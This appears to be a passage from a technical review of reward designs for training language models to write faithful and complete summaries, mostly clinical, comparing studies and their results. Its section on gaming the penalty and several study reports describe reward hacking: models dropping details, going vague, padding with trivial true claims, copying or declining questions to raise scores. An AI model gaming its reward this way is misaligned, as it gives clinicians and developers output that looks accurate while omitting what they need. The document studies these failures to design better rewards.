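In reinforcement learning, the model writes summaries, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes summaries with high rewards more probable. Roit and colleagues based the reward on their entailment model:

reward = (1 − α) × ln(probability that the article implies the summary) − α × drift

Drift is how far the model has moved from its original behavior. Penalizing drift helps the model keep its other summarizing skills. The researchers tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, with different sampling settings for each.

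| | Original model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters found full support | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters found the important information | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The summaries became shorter, yet raters more often found the important information in them. The study did not count omitted facts, however, and the result may not hold for long records. In a one-sentence news summary, dropping a doubtful detail can make the main point clearer, but a discharge summary may need all ten facts in its answer key.

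The researchers also looked at 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime for which police arrested two people. In 13 it had used vaguer wording, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". A much smaller model learned to write summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

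Training also couldn't remove errors that the entailment model accepted. With α = 0.1, that model approved 94.7% of summaries, but human raters found only 56.6% fully supported. Among 39 summaries that the raters rejected, 28 had small additions such as a name, number or job title, and the entailment model had approved most of these.

### How a model can game the penalty

A penalty on unsupported claims can favor a worse summary. If the reward depends on the whole summary being correct, a shorter summary is more likely to be rewarded. When each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a one-claim summary is entirely correct 90% of the time, but a ten-claim summary only 35% of the time. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, the model can increase it by including only the claims most likely to be supported.

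A model can also avoid inventing content by being vague. "Doctors reviewed her medication" is less likely to be wrong than "doctors stopped warfarin on day 4", but the family doctor can't tell from it what to prescribe.

A model can also lower its error rate without removing any errors, by adding trivial true claims. If two of a summary's ten claims are false, the error rate is 20%. Adding 30 true claims, such as the times when nurses took the patient's blood pressure, lowers the rate to 2 in 40, or 5%, and makes the summary four times as long. Penalizing the number of false claims instead of the rate would prevent this, but it would strengthen the incentive to write less, since a blank summary contains no false claims.

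*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a model is rewarded in training for the share of its sentences that are supported. The task was answering questions from supplied passages, and the training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model.

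| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Text copied from the passages | Questions declined | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 56 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

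Every method raised support but made the model less likely to include the expected answers. A developer who looked only at the first column would have chosen plain GRPO, which cut answers to 14 words. Penalizing copying led the model to decline most questions or answer with empty sentences, such as "The song was released."

Their own method gives a sentence credit only if the passages support it, the model has not copied it, and it says more than the question did. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves typically fell by 38%, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46%. The method prevents the worst shortcuts, but it does not check whether the supported sentences are the ones a reader needs. Withholding credit for copied sentences could also do harm in a medical summary, where the safest way to state a dose may be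 to repeat the chart's wording.

Rewarding detail invites padding. Chen and colleagues considered a reward with one term for accuracy and another for the number of correct claims:

correct / (total + 1) + λ × ln(1 + correct)

λ sets the weight of the second term. In the dilution example, padding improves both terms, raising the first from 8/11 = 0.73 to 38/41 = 0.93 and the logarithm in the second from 2.20 to 3.66. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

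The researchers therefore added a third term, which rewards an answer if an LLM judge rates it better than one from the original model. With all three terms, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. That increase doesn't measure coverage, though, because there was no list of facts that each answer should include. Rewarding answers for including specific facts from an answer key would address coverage more directly.

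### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both dilution and excessive caution. Their model conducts medical consultations and gives health advice rather than summarizing records. During training on health advice, a judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A separate program splits the response into claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each. It labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain, and the last two labels count as errors.

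The program merges claims that mean the same thing, then gives each remaining claim a weight. The factual penalty is the weight of the erroneous claims divided by the weight of all claims. The reward is

reward = task score − gate × factual penalty

The gate rises with the task score, from below 0.01 at a score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. A weak response therefore receives almost no penalty for doubtful claims, which lets the model learn the task first.

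The weights are supposed to represent importance, but they measure how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the response. A trivial claim such as "drink enough water" could get a high weight because it closely matches the sentence it was extracted from. Merging repeated claims stops a model from diluting its errors by rewording one true claim, but the model could still dilute them with 30 different trivial claims. In a hospital summary, weighting claims by harm would make more sense.

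The gate can also give the worse response a higher reward when errors are common. With a factual penalty of 0.20, a response with a task score of 0.80 gets a reward of about 0.78, while one with a task score of 0.95 gets only 0.75. At the model's actual error rates, which were well below 20%, the better response would still get the higher reward.

| | Without the factual penalty | With it |
|---|---|---|
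| HealthBench score | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Refuted claims | 4.68% | 2.45% |
| Uncertain claims | 3.64% | 2.07% |

Errors fell by almost half, and the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by about one point. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced errors by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score, so the combination of weights and gate helped. HealthBench gives credit for useful content, so it is a rough check on excessive caution. It does not count facts omitted from a patient's record, so the method's effect on omissions in summaries is unknown.

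A developer adapting the method would have to check claims against the patient's record, since medical guidelines can't show whether doctors stopped her warfarin. They would also need to be careful about reusing verdicts. The Baichuan team's program stores its verdicts and applies them to later claims with similar meanings, which cuts searches by about 85%. But the team warns that it may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same, so the program could give a wrong dose the verdict for the right one.

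## Training for support and coverage together

A reward can also include a term for coverage, so that a model loses points when it leaves out a fact. The developer then has to decide how many points to deduct for each kind of error.

### A separate reward for each error

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on a related task, writing long answers to questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked the errors in answers by T5-large, an older and much smaller model than current ones. The researchers used those marks to train three reward models:

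- **Relevance** scores each part of a sentence and penalizes irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text.
- **Facts** scores each sentence and penalizes claims that the passages do not support.
- **Completeness** gives the whole answer one score.

The fact score shows the model which sentence was wrong, but the completeness score can only apply to the whole answer because a missing fact has no position in the text.

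The total reward is a weighted sum of these scores, minus a penalty for drift. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed and varied the weight for relevance.

| Weight for relevance | Relevant sentence parts | Sentences with no factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
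| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Support and coverage rose together in this study, but relevance fell. Longer answers included more material from the passages, which made them more accurate and more complete. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew 76% longer and the model copied large parts of the passages. Removing the completeness reward lowered the completeness score from 0.27 to 0.12, and removing the fact reward lowered it further, to −0.18, because the model then answered from memory.

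These scores came from the reward models themselves, which matched human judgments only 70% to 78% of the time. Human annotators also compared answers from the model trained with separate rewards with those from a model trained on people's overall preferences. They found the first model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and about equal in the rest.

### F1 as the reward

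Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used a single reward that depends on both support and coverage. The researchers, who work for Oracle Health, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients:

1. GPT-4o lists the claims in each conversation once, and the program saves the list as an answer key.
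2. Llama writes three different notes on the conversation.
3. GPT-4o splits each note into claims. It checks what share of them the conversation supports and what share of the answer key the note covers.
4. The program calculates F1 from these two shares and multiplies it by 10 to get the reward.
5. GRPO makes notes with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

For a group of three notes, training increases the value of

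(1/3) × sum over the notes of [ln(probability of the note) × (its reward − the group's average reward)]

Suppose the model writes three summaries of the hospital stay from the start of this report:

| Summary | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with all its errors | 6.67 | −0.36 |
| The original without the penicillin allergy | 7.06 | +0.03 |
| The original plus the repeat chest scan | 7.37 | +0.34 |

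Training would reinforce the third summary most, even though it still contains the false allergy. The reward applies to the whole text, so the model needs many such groups to learn which claims raise it.

Jhaveri and colleagues used 1,000 conversations, 800 for training and 200 for testing. They also tested the model on ACI-Bench, which they had not used for training.

| | Support before | Support after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
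|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.844 | 0.899 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.652 | 0.697 |

After training, the share of unsupported claims on the main test set fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, a drop of about 35%. The share of answer-key claims missing from the notes fell from 35.4% to 30.8%, a drop of about 13%. The method does not count contradictions separately.

The researchers also tried setting the reward to zero for any note with an F1 below 0.6. With this cut-off, F1 reached 0.780 after two rounds of training, compared with 0.782 after three rounds without it. They conclude that the cut-off speeds up training, but they don't report the F1 after two rounds without it, which might have been just as high.

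### How much F1 pays for each improvement

The effect of a small improvement on F1 depends on the current levels of support (P) and coverage (R). Differentiating F1 = 2PR / (P + R) gives

gain per unit of support = [2R(P + R) − 2PR] / (P + R)² = 2R² / (P + R)²

gain per unit of coverage = [2P(P + R) − 2PR] / (P + R)² = 2P² / (P + R)²

At the start of training on the Oracle Health data, support (P) was 0.844 and coverage (R) was 0.646. One more percentage point of support would have raised F1 by about 0.38 points, and one more point of coverage would have raised it by about 0.64. The second gain is (P/R)², or about 1.7, times the first, so F1 rises more when the lower of the two scores improves than when the higher one improves by the same amount.

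Yet support rose by 5.5 points on the main test set and coverage by only 4.6, possibly because a model can more easily stop making a doubtful claim than start including a fact it usually omits. GRPO can reinforce such a fact only if at least one of the three notes in a group contains it. If the model includes a fact in 5% of its notes, only about 14% of groups will contain it (1 − 0.95³), and the other groups provide no training signal for including it.

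The answer key could also be part of the reason. It gives every claim in the conversation equal weight, and some of the claims counted as missing may not belong in a good note.

The length of the note could matter too. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), which uses the F1 of medical concepts as its reward, warns that a single reward for a long note can be spread too thinly across its words. This would weaken the training signal for both unsupported and missing content.

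The Oracle Health study did not test any of these explanations. The pattern also did not hold on ACI-Bench, where coverage rose by 4.4 points and support by 2.2, close to what one would expect from the formula. The smaller gain in coverage may therefore be specific to the main test set.

All these results come from single consultations, which are far shorter than a hospital chart, and from one 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024. The same GPT-4o evaluator gave both the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce what that evaluator scores highly.

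Jhaveri and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training. It more often preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and counted fewer omissions and hallucinations in them. The abstract says it also preferred them for factuality, but the results section reports that the two versions were about even. The prompt labeled the notes "Base" and "GRPO", so the comparison was not blind. LLM judges are also unreliable at detecting omissions without a list of facts to check.

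### Choosing a different balance

A developer who cares more about omissions can use a weighted version of F1:

Fβ = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

This multiplies the reward for coverage, relative to support, by β². With β² = 2 and the Oracle Health starting scores, a one-point gain in coverage would raise the reward 3.4 times as much as a one-point gain in support.

*SUMONE* (2026), a summarizer for the memory of AI agents, adds precision and recall in its reward, so a point of either always earns the same amount. The reward also subtracts a length penalty, because otherwise the model could score well by keeping most of the original text. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which summarizes long documents with images, bases half its reward on a keyword score because omissions were the main problem in early experiments.

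Keywords are a weak basis for a medical reward, though. "Warfarin" appears in both "doctors stopped warfarin" and "warfarin continued", so a summary that contradicts the record could still receive full credit for matching the keyword.

The best balance can also depend on who will read the text. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains one model with a setting between 0 and 1 that shifts the balance between precision and recall. A hospital could use a similar setting to get fuller drafts when a doctor will check them and more cautious drafts when nobody will.

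### Rewarding clinical significance

In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to summarize Thai medical consultations and tried to teach it which facts matter. Before writing a note, the model lists the facts in the transcript with a supporting quote for each, then assigns each fact one of six levels of significance, from "diagnosis-impacting" to "irrelevant".

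Five rewards, each between 0 and 1, cover different parts of the output:

- how well the list of facts matches a reference list (F1)
- the share of listed facts with the correct significance level
- whether the note has the right format
- the share of reference facts that the note covers
- the share of the note's statements that the transcript supports

The significance reward depends only on the labels, so a model could correctly label a penicillin allergy as required information, leave it out of the note and still receive the full reward. The completeness reward would fall, but only by as much as it would for any other missing fact.

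The study compares the full reward with a simpler one that covers only completeness and support, as in the Oracle Health study. The figures below are for 50 consultations, with the same prompt throughout.

| Training | Support | Coverage of all facts | Coverage of important facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Completeness and support rewards | 84.8% | 61.8% | 71.0% |
| All five rewards | 87.1% | 62.1% | 71.2% |

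Nearly all the improvement in coverage came with the simpler reward, which slightly reduced support. Adding the other three rewards brought support back up by 2.3 points but raised coverage of important facts by only 0.2 points. On a second set of 44 consultations, the three extra rewards raised support by 1.1 points and coverage by 0.3 points.

The researchers never removed the significance reward by itself, so its own effect is unknown. For example, the extra support could have come from the reward for listing facts correctly. Some of it could also be due to chance, since there were only 50 consultations.

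This study and the Oracle Health study both rewarded support and coverage, but their results differed. In this study, unsupported statements hardly changed, while missing facts fell by 32%. Gemma had more room to improve on coverage because it started at 44%, compared with Llama's 65%, but the studies also used different prompts, languages and evaluators.

The conversations averaged 328 words in the first set and 703 in the second. As in the Oracle Health study, the main scores were also part of the reward, which Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Performance dropped on transcripts from speech-recognition software, where the best support score with the full reward was 72.7%.

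*RadHiera* (2025), which generates radiology reports, connects the reward to severity more directly. It gives more weight to matching the correct diagnosis for critical conditions, such as a collapsed lung. The reward for training a summarizer could similarly give more credit for covering the facts whose omission would do the most harm.

### Feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness

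Preference training can combine several goals by changing how a program chooses the better summary in each pair. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, collected summaries by 13 models of news, reports, medical papers, interviews, meetings and other texts. Llama 3 70B scored each summary on three measures:

- **Faithfulness**: the share of its sentences that the source supports
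- **Completeness**: the share of key facts that it covers
- **Conciseness**: the share of its sentences that contain a key fact

In each pair, the preferred summary needed an average score of at least 80%, and the rejected one had to score at least 20 points lower. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs. They also trained separate versions on pairs chosen by only one measure.

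| Basis for choosing pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 |
| Completeness only | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 |
| Conciseness only | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 |
| Average of all three | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training for completeness alone slightly increased unsupported content. Training for conciseness alone raised the share of missing key facts from 42% to 51%, which would be a serious problem in a discharge summary. Training for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together kept most of the gain in faithfulness and about half of the gain in completeness.

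An automatic evaluator produced these scores, but human annotators also checked 70 summaries from each of the main models. In their judgment, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 9.8% to 2.0% with the combined training, and that of missing key facts fell from 36.4% to 30.3%. This is stronger evidence than the Oracle Health scores, which came from the same model that supplied the feedback.

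The results also depended on the feedback model and how it scored summaries. When Llama 3 70B rated the three qualities from 1 to 5, training left completeness almost unchanged, at 0.581. Completeness rose to 0.614 only when the feedback model checked individual sentences and key facts. Feedback from the smaller Llama 3 8B left faithfulness at 0.836, lower than before training.

The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the detailed feedback left all three scores slightly below those of the original model. The researchers suspect the reward model could not rate summaries accurately.

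Song and colleagues excluded documents longer than 8,000 tokens. Their method weights the three measures equally, which they note may not be the best balance.

### Edits that add or remove facts

Another way to make preference pairs is to edit a summary. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to improve or worsen summaries of clinical notes by adding and removing information. In a summary of the hospital stay, a harmful edit might remove the repeat chest scan or add a false allergy.

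The researchers trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on the pairs using DPO or SALT. SALT compares the two summaries word by word, making words found only in the better summary more probable and those found only in the worse one less probable. Unlike DPO, it therefore marks where the edit was.

A doctor and two medical students checked the edits for ten examples. When GPT-4 tried to make a summary worse, 72% of its removals succeeded, compared with 35% of its additions. When it tried to improve a summary, 52% of its additions helped, compared with 12% of its removals. GPT-4 was therefore better at creating and repairing omissions than at inserting and removing false claims. The models may have learned more from the pairs about omissions than about hallucinations, although the paper's main aim was to reduce hallucinations.

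Training pairs made by damaging good summaries worked better than pairs made by repairing poor ones. Reviewers preferred GPT-4's "improved" version to the original in only 27% of cases, so many of the repaired pairs probably trained the model to favor the worse summary.

Two medical students compared 50 summaries from two Llama 2 models, one trained with SALT on summaries that GPT-4 had damaged and the other with ordinary fine-tuning. They preferred the SALT model 74% of the time. They judged missing and incorrect information together, so the result does not show which type of error became less common.

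The benefit may not extend to other models or texts. When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same kind of data and tested it on their mixed documents, completeness fell from 0.583 to 0.520. The average they report implies that faithfulness also fell, from 0.864 to about 0.79. They think the small amount of data and its narrow focus on clinical notes caused the declines.

### Penalizing contradictions

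Few rewards explicitly include contradictions. *Beyond N-grams* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a reward for writing radiology reports from X-ray images. An LLM judge compares each generated report with the radiologist's and scores its accuracy, relevance and completeness. The accuracy score falls if the generated report contains a hallucination or contradicts the radiologist's. Early in training, most of the reward depends on matching words and medical terms, but the judge's scores gradually count for more.

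The study did not isolate the effect of the contradiction penalty, because Wang and colleagues removed the judge's three scores together. On the largest dataset, this lowered ROUGE-L, a form of ROUGE that looks for matching words in the same order, from 0.271 to 0.258. That drop is weak evidence about contradictions. They also show a report from early in training that describes both cloudy areas in the lungs and clear lungs, and a later one that is consistent, but one example is not enough to tell how often such errors occurred.

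An older study of the same task, *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation* (Miura, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to an isolated test. It began with a reward for mentioning the same medical terms as the radiologist's report. This reward gives credit for "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) even if one report says it is present and the other says it is absent. A second version used another model to detect such conflicts and withheld credit for the terms involved.

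| | Matching terms only | With the contradiction check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46.3% | 50.3% |
| Recall | 73.2% | 65.1% |
| F1 | 56.7% | 56.7% |

With the check, the model reported fewer false findings but missed more real ones. F1 stayed the same, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the change. The researchers did not count contradictions directly. The second reward also gave credit for some terms that did not match exactly, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of the check.

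A developer could give contradictions their own weight by using the rule that counts each error once. If a summary has *C* correct claims, *X* contradictions, *F* fabrications and *O* omissions, a possible reward is

C / (C + xX + fF + oO)

where x, f and o are the weights. F1 is the special case x = 1, f = o = 0.5. For the hospital stay, F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.78 if the model corrects the warfarin error and to 0.74 if it adds the chest scan. With x = 3, the reward starts at 0.55 and rises to 0.78 for the correction but only 0.61 for the scan. None of these studies tests such a reward, and it would need a checker that can reliably tell contradictions from fabrications.

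### Measured effects of each signal

The table compares each trained model with its starting point unless it names another comparison. The study by Hegselmann and colleagues from the previous section is included because it counted all three errors. In the other studies, "unsupported content" can include contradictions. The percentages are relative changes in the error rate, and the studies measured errors differently, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the methods.

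| Signal | Errors targeted | Unsupported content | Omissions | Contradictions | Record tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned examples (Hegselmann and colleagues), compared with original examples | Fabrications and contradictions | 16 to 7 unsupported facts | 3.77 to 3.73 per summary | 3 to 4 | Accounts of 20 hospital stays |
| Separate rewards (Wu and colleagues) | Irrelevant, false and missing content | −27% | More complete in 23% of cases, less in 11.5% | Not counted separately | Short sets of passages |
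| F1 reward (Jhaveri and colleagues) | Unsupported and missing claims | −35% | −13% | Not counted separately | Single consultations |
| Five rewards (Kalavantavanich and colleagues) | Unsupported and missing facts, wrong significance labels | −1% | −32% | Not counted separately | Consultations averaging 328 words |
| Preference pairs based on three measures (Song and colleagues) | Unsupported, missing and unnecessary content | −80% | −17% | Not counted separately | Documents of up to 8,000 tokens |
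| Edited summaries (Mishra and colleagues) | False and missing facts | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | Short clinical notes |
| Judge's scores for accuracy, relevance and completeness (Wang and colleagues) | All three errors | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | X-ray images |
| Contradiction check (Miura and colleagues), compared with matching terms only | Contradictions | −7% | +30% | Not counted separately | X-ray images |
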